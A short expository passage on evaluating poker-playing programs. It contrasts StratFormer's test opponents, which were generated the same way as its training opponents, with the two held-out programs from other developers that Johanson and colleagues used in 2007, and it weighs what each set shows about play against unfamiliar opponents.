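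The source of the test opponents therefore matters as much as their number. StratFormer was not trained on its 12 test opponents, but they were generated the same way as the 50 it was trained on, by distorting equilibrium play in the same six directions. The two programs that Johanson and colleagues held out in 2007 came from other developers, so they give better evidence about unfamiliar opponents. But there were only two, and both had entered the same poker competition under the same rules.
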